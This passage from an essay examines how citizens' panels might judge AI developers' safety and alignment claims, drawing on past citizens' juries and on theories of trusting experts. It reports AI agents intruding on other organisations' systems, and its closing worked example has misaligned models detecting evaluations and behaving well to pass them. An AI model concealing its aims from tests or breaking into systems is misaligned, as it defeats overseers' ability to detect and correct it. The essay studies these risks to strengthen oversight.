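| Frazier: constitution council | Choose three constitutions for AI models | 100 Americans serving two years | A three-month briefing and CAISI's analysis | A condition of federal contracts | CAISI would help to brief the council and could recall it |
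| Connected by Data: citizens' review | Review AI summits and scientific reports | Members of the public | The summits and reports themselves | Advice | Summit hosts or the UN would have to make room for it |

One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes a Global AI Assembly as part of a plan for public control over AI's rules, incentives, wealth and ownership. The plan is mainly about who should own and direct the industry, so it would settle few disputes about whether a given model is safe.

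### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang begin with 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He also promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems, much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang don't expect this apparent agreement to end the race, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would take advantage of any restraint. American companies and officials then use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

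Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a parable of Rousseau's, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a certain but much smaller meal, but then the stag escapes. All the hunters would prefer to share the stag, and they chase hares only if they stop trusting each other. In the AI race, the stag is development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

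Some invented numbers show why trust matters so much. They give the value to one country of each combination of choices.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 from racing. Slowing down is better only if 4p > p + 2, so p must be more than two-thirds. Two governments that both want a joint slowdown would still race if each were only 60% confident that the other would slow down.

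On this view, the countries can solve the problem without a world government, but they need what Landemore and Tang call assurance. Someone has to verify that each player is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness whom all the players believe has to vouch for it. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could do the verifying. But the companies would engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company would have little reason to trust them, and a rival government even less. The citizens' assembly is meant to be the witness that all the players believe.

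The argument fails if a lead is worth more than a shared slowdown. Suppose racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does (5 against 4 if the rival slows down, 2 against 0 if it races), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Even perfect assurance would be useless, since a government certain of its rival's restraint would race ahead.

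Some leaders talk as if this were the real situation. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead in unsafe AI could also ruin whoever holds it. If they are right, governments need to be convinced of the danger before a witness to each other's restraint would be useful to them.

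According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Amodei wrote in his proposal that companies in democratic countries could not slow down by more than America's lead over China. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. In response, China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether a joint slowdown is meant to benefit both sides if one withholds chips from the other.

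### What an assembly would add to the evaluators' findings

Members of an assembly would know less about an AI company than the evaluators who had worked inside it. The assembly's endorsement would be useful only if it made a falsely reassuring report less likely, or at least led outsiders to believe that it did.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be slowing down or racing. It then receives a report that the rival is slowing down. If such a report always appears when the claim is true, and appears with probability q when it is false, the government's confidence in the claim should rise from one-half to 1/(1 + q). This exceeds two-thirds only if q is less than one-half. If q = 1, the report would have appeared either way, so the government's confidence should stay at one-half.

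A citizens' assembly could do little about a company that deceives evaluators, for example by training a model at a data centre they never visit. It could do more about evaluators who soften their findings to keep their access, or a company that edits a report before anyone else sees it. If the assembly appointed and paid the evaluators, received their reports directly and published them, the company would have fewer ways to influence the result. Most of the benefit would come from these powers, which an independent board of scientists could also have.

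Citizens have a stronger claim to decide what the evaluators should look for. How slowly frontier AI should advance depends partly on how much risk people will accept in return for earlier medical or economic benefits. Landemore and Tang say that companies currently define the thresholds. An assembly could set them instead, and the evaluators could report whether companies had kept to them.

Governments can also check on a rival by sending their own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A government will probably trust its own inspectors more than any panel of citizens. But AI companies would be very reluctant to show their methods to a rival country's experts, because methods are far easier to copy than missiles. Companies might find an assembly easier to accept, because it could receive conclusions without the technical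 secrets behind them.

It would still be hard to find members whom both the American and Chinese governments believed. In a global assembly of 100 people with places in proportion to population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. American officials might object to those numbers and ask whether the Chinese members could speak freely.

In their work on "authoritarian deliberation", Baogang He and Mark Warren found that Chinese authorities had organised deliberation with real influence on local decisions without giving up political control. In 2005, for instance, officials in the township of Zeguo used a deliberative poll to help decide which building projects to fund. He and Warren distinguish deliberation, in which people influence decisions by giving reasons, from democracy, in which they share the power to decide. An authoritarian government can gain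 information and legitimacy from deliberation while it controls the agenda. He and Warren thought the practice might strengthen such a government or eventually open the way to more democracy.

Chinese members could therefore contribute views of their own. They might discuss AI in hospitals as freely as Zeguo's residents discussed roads, but publicly saying that a Chinese company had broken an international promise would be far more dangerous for them. Secret ballots would offer some protection, but other governments could still suspect that officials had influenced who took part. The same doubt applies, less severely, to members from any country whose government has a stake in the AI race.

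### Frazier's council of 100

Frazier avoids the international problem by starting with one government's purchases. Council members would spend three months learning how AI works and how constitutions shape models. They would then choose three constitutions from proposals by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 electronic signatures. The choices would last two years, after which a new council could keep, amend or replace them. CAISI could recall the council earlier if advances in AI made a constitution inadequate.

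A company could ignore the council and give up federal contracts that carried the condition. Frazier expects few companies to do so, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. The contract condition is the most practical feature of his plan, because the council's choice would have consequences without anyone having to decide each time whether to take its advice.

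Choosing a constitution is mainly a question of values, which suits a citizens' panel. But the council would also need to know whether models trained on a constitution follow it. Frazier calls these documents "very effective" and suggests that Anthropic's recent models may be its most aligned. Yet Hendrix lists Anthropic among the companies whose agents intruded on other organisations' systems in the following months, so a model's written principles evidently don't guarantee its conduct.

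In Frazier's plan, CAISI would test how models perform under each constitution, screen the proposals, and probably play a central part in preparing the council's briefing. The council would then depend on a single government agency for most of its information. Frazier says CAISI would not choose the constitutions, but an agency can influence a choice considerably by deciding what the decision-makers read. A second evaluator from outside government, with equal access to the models, would give members findings to compare with CAISI's.

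The rules for entry could also favour the companies. They already have constitutions and staff to improve them, whereas a citizens' group would have to collect 100,000 signatures. Since members could only select from the list, they might be choosing among three documents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have used anyway.

### Dividing the work between citizens and experts

There is a good case for giving citizens a limited role. An assembly is well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and there is usually time to discuss these questions. It is also well placed to judge afterwards whether a company or government respected the limits citizens set.

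Working out why an AI agent has just broken into another company's computers requires specialists who can read logs and code, and they may have only hours before the damage spreads. Even the hurried French conference of 1998 took about six months to prepare, so no citizens' panel could have met in time to help contain the Hugging Face break-in.

By this standard, Frazier's council and Landemore's consultation have suitable tasks, since both concern how AI ought to behave. Connected by Data's option also fits. Citizens reviewing a scientific report could ask its authors what they had left out, and citizens reviewing a summit could check what governments had done since the last one. Landemore and Tang's assembly fits less well because a witness to a slowdown has to vouch for a highly technical fact about the present.

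The division is less clear in practice. Reviewers can't judge whether a company acted responsibly without knowing what happened, so they too would depend on investigators. Technical work also involves value judgements. An evaluator who decides that a 1% rate of unauthorised actions is low enough to call a model "controlled" is deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### Speed, secrecy and dangerous information

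Citizens could set the rules for emergencies in advance. An assembly might decide, for example, that a company must shut down any agent that enters an outside system without permission and must inform a regulator the same day. Officials could then act at once within limits the public had accepted, and a later panel could review what they did.

A standing body would also save time. Members of Frazier's council would already be trained when a new problem arose, whereas the convener of a new body would first have to recruit and train people. But members who serve for two years repeatedly meet the same officials and companies. They may become less like the ordinary citizens they are supposed to represent, and lobbyists would know whom to approach.

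Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence secret, including customers' data and details that would help competitors, but they can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results. Some evidence is dangerous to share with anyone, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. Forty people chosen by lot, without security checks, are more likely to leak it than a small team of evaluators.

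For most purposes, members wouldn't need the dangerous details. To judge whether a company handled a risk properly, they would need to know what the evaluators tested, how often the model succeeded, what safeguards were in place and where the experts disagreed. They wouldn't need to see the code, for example, to understand that a model had found a way into a power company's network.

Whoever decides what to remove, though, could remove inconvenient facts along with dangerous ones, so the company should not have the final say. An outside evaluator who had read the full material could tell members in writing whether the omissions changed its meaning, and a few members could obtain security clearance to check. Neither safeguard is complete, because the other members would still have to trust the evaluator or their cleared colleagues, much as Oregon voters trust a panel whose hearings they did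 not attend.

### Who could convene such a body without controlling it

Landemore and Tang want an assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. But an assembly needs evidence from inside the companies, and only the companies, or governments that can compel them, can provide it. A wholly independent assembly might be free to reach any conclusion but have very little evidence to base it on.

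Landemore would let companies begin the process, because OpenAI, Google and Meta each reach about a billion people a month. She appeals by name to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to fund it and lend their platforms. Her own experience is a reason for caution, since she advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on public input and writes that it never came close to what the company's reach could have supported. Company-sponsored forums have also tended to cover how people want to use AI, not whether a company should release it.

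Landemore prefers the UN for the concluding assembly, to guarantee that technology companies do not end up owning a process they began. The UN has better standing than any company to speak for people in countries that build no frontier models. But its members are governments, and China and the United States, the two in the AI race, are among the most powerful. They could delay an assembly, underfund it or try to exclude questions about their own companies. The UN's scientific panel on AI has already faced complaints that outsiders could not check its independence.

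Universities and foundations would be more independent of governments, but they have no authority to demand evidence, and their funders may have interests in AI. A university may also have a stake in the subject, as EPFL's AI Center did in the Swiss assembly.

No convener is perfectly neutral, so it is better to divide the convener's powers. Governments could pay into a fund several years in advance, so that none could punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing money. A statistical office could choose the members by public lottery. Critics and supporters of the industry could each nominate witnesses, and members could add their own. A law could require companies to answer the assembly's requests for evidence. Courts are a rough precedent, since governments pay for them and enforce their orders without deciding their cases.

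### What happens to advice without a binding commitment

President Emmanuel Macron made France's Citizens' Convention for Climate a much clearer promise than most panels get. In 2019 he asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a socially fair way. He said he would pass their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. In June 2020 the members delivered 149 proposals. Macron rejected three within days, including a tax on dividends, and accepted the rest in principle.

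The government's climate bill then left out or weakened many of the others. When members met again in early 2021 to grade the response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Parliament passed the bill that summer. A planned referendum on adding the climate to the constitution never took place because the two chambers could not agree on the wording.

The convention led to legislation, so calling it a failure would be unfair. Parliament is also entitled to amend proposals from 150 unelected people. But "without filter" could mean either that Macron would forward the proposals unchanged or that they would become law unchanged. Members and much of the public understood it in the second sense, which made the disappointment worse.

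A convener could avoid this by promising less and making the promise enforceable. A law might require a minister or company to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date and give reasons for any rejection. A stronger rule would put a recommendation into effect unless parliament voted it down. Frazier's link to federal contracts is stronger still, though a later administration could cancel it.

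Landemore accepts that her global constitution would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. She adds that countries and companies that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. This threat would work against a country with few chips of its own, but it would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. Landemore admits she can offer no guarantee. The Declaration also gained its influence slowly, and she believes there may be very little time to act on AI.

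Ordinary public consultations on AI have achieved even less. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied consultations by the governments of Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 submissions. In Colombia, academics sent 57.5% of them. None of the governments publicised its consultation widely, and officials showed little sign of responding to the submissions. A panel chosen by lot would include people who never respond to consultations, but officials can ignore its report just as easily.

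### Language models as a faster substitute

The first stage of Landemore's plan could produce a draft within months. Companies would use their AI models to ask people what they want the technology to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models would then combine the answers into the draft, with separate results for different regions. In the second stage, people would discuss the issues with each other online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft. Local and national citizens' assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible. A global assembly could approve, change or replace the result.

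A billion users would still not be a random sample, because people without internet access and people who avoid chatbots out of distrust would be missing. Landemore concedes that the draft would have limited legitimacy, and compares it to early democratic constitutions, which excluded women. Later generations corrected the exclusion and kept the constitutions. This is a fair defence of starting imperfectly, provided that the later stages happen. If money or interest ran out after the first stage, a handful of companies would have written the text and could claim the world's support for it.

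Landemore also raises the problem of bias in the models. The Economist compared 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. A model with such leanings might summarise a religious objection as a minor concern, and nobody could easily tell from the final text. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions considered and dropped, but the same few companies would control all the models.

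Researchers have tested a more radical substitute, in which AI agents deliberate. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. An agent interviews a person about an issue, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another model writes the group's policy.

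The researchers first used simulated people with life stories written by a language model. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Real people would surely have argued more, so the researchers switched to a task that forced disagreement, in which each group divided a budget among four safety priorities.

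They ran 5,947 of these budget discussions. A simulated person got closer to her preferred budget if she told her agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were built on Claude. In a citizens' assembly, a facilitator can ask a talkative member to let others speak. A system of agents would need similar rules, such as a limit on how much each one can write. Otherwise, people who knew how to instruct their agents would have an unfair advantage.

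In a second experiment, 746 Americans tried three methods of dividing a safety budget and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Average satisfaction was 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent, and 6.1 for giving their views to a single AI model. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part directly, which matches the results of one questionnaire. But agents closed only a little over half of the gap on the 1-to-10 scale (0.8 of 1.5 points) and about 40% on ratings given during the process. Participants considered agents almost as fair as taking part directly.

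People who took part "directly" joined a discussion with four AI agents, so no participant deliberated with another human. When the researchers asked participants to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly. Since they had no such discussion in the study, their answers reflect what they expected and are weak evidence of how an agent compares with a citizens' jury.

The study also measured satisfaction and fairness, which concern perceived legitimacy, but not whether the agents read evidence correctly. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could one day examine technical or confidential material that companies and governments can't show to the public, though they did not test this. This would address the problem of secrecy, but a person would be unable to check what her agent had seen or whether it had understood. An agent built on a company's model would also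 have a conflict of interest in assessing that company's safety claims, and it makes little sense to rely on such models to judge whether they can be trusted.

Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, which seems right. Agents could help members of a human panel find contradictions in a long safety report or collect questions from thousands of people outside the panel, as long as the members checked the results and wrote the findings themselves.

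### Steps taken by late 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries. Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, had urged the organisers to bring in citizens' voices. CADE lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the recurring themes, but this phrase usually refers to organisations with an interest in the subject, not to citizens chosen by lot.

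Campaigners launched a Citizens' Track beside the official meeting on 7 July, according to MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026). In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of AI governance to create "docking points", where officials would have to hear and consider the results of public deliberations worldwide. Connected by Data's citizens' review could report there regularly. The docking points would guarantee a hearing, which is more than the Swiss assembly had, but they would not oblige anyone to act.

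The Swiss government has given the campaign some practical help. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes an online workshop held with the democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in 2027, and the UN will hold its second Dialogue in New York the same year, so the human rights group Global Network Initiative and others are already preparing for both. The website of the Citizens' Track on AI names Connected by Data as the track's interim secretariat and advertised workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

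Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were also setting up a permanent global assembly outside the UN, with climate as its first subject. In the United States, Tech Policy Press mentions a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and panels in Utah. These may reach state and local officials, who have no direct control over how companies train frontier models.

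President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and Eunews reports that his adviser David Sacks told AI companies they were free to slow down on their own. But according to Hendrix, between 55% and 77% of American adults in five national polls in 2026 said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, although each poll worded the question differently.

AI companies have offered more access to experts than to citizens. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access, but neither promise gives a citizens' body any part in choosing the evaluators or reading their reports. Landemore notes that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, mostly about how they use AI and what they hope to do with it. But she points out that users had no part in writing the new constitution the company published in January 2026.

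## What the cases show about judging an alignment claim

None of the organisers described so far reports asking a panel to judge whether an AI system is aligned, but together their panels did most of what such a judgement would involve, including questioning experts who disagreed and deciding whether to believe an interested party's figures. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Who set the question | Who chose the witnesses | Facts in dispute before the panel? | What the panel mainly decided | Check on the findings |
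|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, environmental economics, 2003 | Board of Technology | Members, from the planners' list | Yes, especially the discount rate | Conditions for using a method | Witnesses could correct technical errors |
| France, modified crops, 1998 | Government and a parliamentary office | Members, from one politician's earlier witnesses | Mostly at the final weekend | Conditions for accepting a technology | No official evaluation |
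| South Australia, nuclear waste, 2016 | State government | Jurors, plus three added by organisers | Yes, but with only one business case | Whether to accept a risk, and whom to trust | Reviewers examined the business case, not the jury's report |
| Oregon, ballot measures, 2010–14 | Authors of each measure | Campaigns and organisers; members chose some in 2010 | Yes | Facts about a proposed law, then a vote on it | Researchers checked every sentence |
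| England, AI explanations, 2019 | Regulator and organisers | Organisers | No, only what to prefer | How to weigh accuracy against explanation | No factual findings to check |
| Belgium, AI in Europe, 2024 | Foreign ministry | Apparently the organisers | Little, according to two critics | A general vision | None reported |
| United States, AI glasses, 2025 | Meta and Stanford | An advisory committee supplied many | Little about whether safeguards work | Preferences about a product | Surveys measured opinions, not accuracy |
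| Switzerland, AI, 2025 | Members, within a broad topic | Apparently the organisers | Not reported | Priorities and policies | Exit survey of members |

Panels handled technical evidence best when they had something to compare it with, such as the sociologist's challenge to the discount rate in Denmark or the second chart on prison costs in Oregon. They did worst when no witness raised the crucial point, as with the marker genes in France and the disputed trade-off in England. An alignment panel would therefore need both a critic who disputes the developer's facts and people who would weigh the same facts differently.

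Letting members choose the witnesses doesn't guarantee this. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, rank five ways of choosing them, from recommendations by the convener (worst) to members naming the witnesses (best). South Australia's second jury used a method near the top of this ranking. A reference group suggested 160 names and jurors added 40, but their vote still left them with nobody to explain the financial model. Roberts and colleagues recognise that newcomers to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, and may pick witnesses who share their existing views. The convener of an alignment panel should probably require a few witnesses to appear and let members choose the rest.

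The biggest gap in the evidence, shown in the last column, is that none of these cases shows how often lay panels reach the right answer to a difficult technical question. Oregon is the only case in which anyone checked a panel's factual statements one by one, and the researchers there could compare many of them with the text of the proposed law. An alignment claim has no such text to check it against. The case for trusting a panel with a difficult technical question therefore has to depend largely on how its members would go about answering it.

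### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied a simple form of the problem, in which a novice has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He was responding to John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts "blind". Cristina Lafont makes a similar charge against deference to citizens' panels. Goldman replies that a novice who doesn't have the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have good reasons to think that the expert has them. She can look for evidence in the experts' arguments, credentials, past record, and interests and biases, and in whether other experts agree. All five become less reliable when an AI developer holds the data, but some lose much more reliability than others.

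A novice can rarely check the technical steps in an argument, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman considers this a sign, though not proof, that the first has greater expertise. He is more wary of quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more. Judging experts by whether they answer objections is unfair to critics in a dispute about alignment. A critic who has never seen the developer's logs can't rebut a claim about their contents, so the developer may win every exchange because of its access. When a critic has no answer, jurors should ask whether anyone outside the company could have had one.

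Agreement among experts is worth much less if they depend on each other. Let H be the statement that a model is aligned, and suppose that an expert, X, believes it. A panel should then multiply the odds it gives to H by this ratio:

P(X believes H if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the panel should also multiply by:

P(Y agrees with X if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X if H is false)

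A devoted follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman shows that the same is true of someone who follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether X is right. Y's agreement counts only if Y might have caught X's mistake, for example by running a separate experiment or considering objections that X overlooked.

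Suppose five witnesses tell a panel whether a model is aligned, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. For exactly four it is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and for all five it is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time. If all five instead rely on the same test results, and so are all right or all wrong together, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single witness.

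The same thing happens if just three of the five share a source. Those three always agree, so they form the majority whatever the two independent witnesses say. A panel could easily hear from a developer, a professor and a government adviser who had all read the same safety report. Members should ask each witness what she would still believe if that report were wrong.

Credentials are a more reliable guide, because a company can't take away an outside expert's training by withholding data. But they only show that an expert is skilled, not that the expert has access to the data. Many of the people best qualified to assess an advanced model also work for companies that build such models, so a panel that relied on credentials alone would often side with the industry.

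Interests are usually the easiest thing for a novice to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may prefer to fund research on their more promising drugs, which could explain some of the gap. Goldman is more worried about biases that affect a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding, because a novice has trouble detecting them. Critics of AI companies can have such biases too, since a researcher whose institute exists to study AI takeover has some reason to find the evidence alarming.

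Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best guide. Most people can't predict a solar eclipse, but anyone can check a prediction on the day. Statements about AI can become checkable too. If a developer says no agent will get past its network restrictions in the next six months, jurors can't assess the claim now but could once that period ends. They can also compare a developer's earlier safety reports, and its critics' earlier warnings, with what happened.

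A developer's track record is a less reliable guide to the mistakes that matter most. If a misaligned model hides its aims, the developer's record stays clean until the model acts on them. A method that worked on ten weaker models may also fail on the eleventh because that model can recognise the tests.

### Anderson's criteria and the lack of a consensus

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic about ordinary people. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the Web can find out whom to trust about climate change. She proposes that citizens consider a witness's expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", meaning accountability to other researchers for one's claims.

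Anderson judges expertise by ranking people from the general public, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and the leaders of the field. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, selective use of data and misrepresenting an opponent's arguments. Witnesses act irresponsibly if they refuse to share data without good reason, take their claims to the press before other experts have examined them, or keep repeating a claim without answering a refutation.

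Her example of the last fault is someone who denies evolution and says there are no transitional fossils. When a palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading to modern whales, the denier just repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he has not replied, so this criterion is well suited to a panel. If a critic says that a model suspected it was in a test, and the developer just repeats the model's low rate of misbehaviour, jurors can see that the developer has avoided the point.

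But a false answer can still look like a proper reply. Anderson accepts that the denier would have passed this test if he had said, wrongly, that two of the fossils were reptiles. Some philosophers conclude that novices need expertise to apply such criteria reliably. Unlike someone reading alone on the Web, a panel can immediately ask another expert whether the fossils were reptiles, but this doesn't help if nobody else has seen the evidence.

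The criterion about sharing data is hard to apply to AI companies because they sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, and jurors can't tell from outside whether a particular refusal to share data is justified. The criterion about conflicts of interest counts against every witness from the developer, so jurors who applied it strictly would ignore the only people who had seen all the evidence.

Anderson's most important advice is to follow the consensus of trustworthy experts, which people can find in literature reviews, surveys of researchers and reports from scientific academies. Before there is a consensus, she thinks laypeople should suspend judgement. Specialists still disagree about what caused the incidents of 2026 and how well current tests detect misalignment, so a panel following her advice would often have to say it doesn't know whether a model is aligned.

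Even if a panel suspends judgement, the company will still either release the model or hold it back. Someone has to decide whether the developer must show that the model is safe or its critics must show that it is dangerous. This is a question of acceptable risk, so citizens are well placed to answer it. A panel's ballot should therefore let members answer "not shown" about the evidence, then vote separately on what should happen in that case.

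### How witnesses influenced the Scottish wind farm juries

Goldman and Anderson describe how people could judge experts. Researchers observed what jurors and witnesses actually do when they ran three citizens' juries on onshore wind farms in Scotland in 2013 and 2014. The juries met in towns of similar size. Aberfeldy had a wind farm nearby, Helensburgh had a proposal for one, and Coldstream had neither. There were 47 jurors in total, and each jury met on two Saturdays, two to three weeks apart.

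On the first Saturday, each jury heard one witness who was meant to be neutral, two in favour of wind farms and two against. Witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions for about 20. They answered leftover questions by email before the second Saturday, when jurors deliberated without them. Two organisers stayed in the room to look up what witnesses had said if jurors asked or seemed to have misunderstood. Roberts and colleagues later interviewed all seven witnesses from the three juries.

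Escobar (2015) reports that jurors revised their views in response to the witnesses, and that most developed more nuanced opinions. Juries with a range of views became more moderate, with members moving, for example, from very positive to slightly positive. A less diverse jury that began opposed to wind farms became much more opposed. With only three juries, the effect of a jury's make-up is hard to separate from local circumstances, which Escobar also found influential. Still, the finding is a good reason to balance an AI panel by members' initial opinion of AI, which the Swiss organisers apparently did not do.

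The interviews show that witnesses can be poor judges of the other side's evidence. All seven considered their own evidence reputable and the other witnesses' evidence weak. Several worried about bias in others without acknowledging that they might be biased too. Jurors and other witnesses also doubted that the neutral witness was neutral. An alignment panel should expect the same, and it would learn little from hearing a developer and a critic accuse each other of misusing the facts. It would do better to ask each of them to identify a specific false statement the other has made and give evidence that it is false.

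Four witnesses doubted that the jurors could learn much in the time available, and one thought they had taken in nothing. The researchers who watched the juries disagreed. They saw jurors ask mainly factual questions, return to the evidence in their discussions, and try to work out why witnesses contradicted each other. The researchers had organised the juries, so they had some interest in reporting success. But the witnesses were in a worse position to judge, since most left after their own session and none attended the deliberations.

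The organisation of the evidence had faults. Some witnesses made unsupported claims or showed slides that were too complicated. The organisers had asked to see the slides in advance, but nobody sent them. They had approached 25 people to find seven witnesses, and used a member of their own stewarding board because they couldn't find anyone else. They gave jurors no practice in interpreting evidence before the first witness spoke, and later recommended an introductory session for this. In a real alignment case, a convener with legal powers could insist on written evidence a week beforehand, which would give the other witnesses time to find mistakes.

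Drury (2021), in *Deliberative Quality and Expertise*, analyses arguments from the same juries and finds that those about health and the environment worked as "de facto reasoning", which seems to mean that jurors largely took them as given. On economics, jurors combined the evidence more with what they knew about their own area. If this pattern is general, it is a problem for an alignment panel, because hardly anyone has local knowledge of how a language model behaves when nothing in its input suggests it is being monitored. Jurors may therefore challenge a company's claims about jobs but accept its claims about its tests.

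Other evidence is more reassuring about undue influence. In March 2021, an online panel in Finland discussed measures against COVID-19. Its members learned from the experts and changed some of their opinions, but neither the experts' fields nor their speaking order systematically affected members' views of the measures. Most people had already lived with those measures for a year, so a panel on AI might be easier to sway.

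### An invented panel examines a low-risk rating

In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and risks. Suppose that a regulator asks 24 people to spend six days examining a similar claim about an invented model. The developer's argument has four steps:

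- The model rarely broke its instructions in tests.
- Researchers who studied its internal workings found no hidden goal.
- Monitoring would catch most of the misbehaviour that remains.
- The risk is therefore low.

The jury should first ask what "low" means, since a model might be low-risk in one sense and not in another. "Low" could mean that misalignment is unlikely, that a misaligned model could do little damage, or that the new model is no worse than the last one. The jury can then examine the steps one at a time and ask each main witness different questions.

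The developer has seen the most evidence, so jurors should ask what it has left out and what could have changed its conclusion:

- What would the model have had to do in your tests for you to rate the risk as medium?
- Which tests did you run but leave out of the report, and why?
- How often did the model's written reasoning mention that it might be in a test, and how did it behave when it didn't mention this?
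- Did you train the model on any of the tests you are now citing, or on similar ones?
- What have your earlier models done that your earlier reports failed to predict?
- Who in the company disagreed with the rating, and may we hear from them?

The outside evaluator's value depends on her independence and access:

- Who pays you, who can end your access, and who read your report before you published it?
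- Which of your conclusions come from tests you designed and ran yourself?
- What did you ask to see that the company didn't show you?
- How do you know how often your test catches a misaligned model?
- If this model were misaligned and hiding it, which of your results would look different?

A critic should face equally hard questions:

- Which of the developer's factual statements do you accept?
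- What result would have persuaded you that the risk was low?
- How much of your case depends on guesses about evidence you haven't seen?
- What have you predicted about earlier models, and were you right?
- What do you or your organisation gain if we agree with you?

Jurors can learn from the answers without technical training. If the developer can't name any result that would have led to a worse rating, its tests didn't influence the rating. If the evaluator says that a model hiding its aims would have produced all the same results, her results are no evidence that this model isn't hiding its aims.

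The jury also needs to know how much passing a test lowers the chance that a model is misaligned. Suppose that 10% of models like this one are misaligned, and that the test flags 80% of the misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are misaligned, and the test passes 20 of them. It also passes 855 of the 900 aligned models. So 20 of the 875 models that pass, or 2.3%, are misaligned.

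If half of the 80 misaligned models that the test would have flagged recognise that they are being tested and behave well, the test passes 60 misaligned models instead of 20. The misaligned share of the models that pass then rises to 60 out of 915, or 6.6%. The table also shows the case in which all 80 recognise the test.

| Misaligned models that recognise the test, out of the 80 it would have flagged | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned share of those that pass |
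|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| 80 | 100 | 855 | 10.5% |

In the last row, the risk is slightly higher after a pass, rising from 10% to 10.5%, because the only models the test still flags are aligned ones. A developer could truthfully report in all three cases that its model had passed, so the jury can't tell from the pass alone which row applies.

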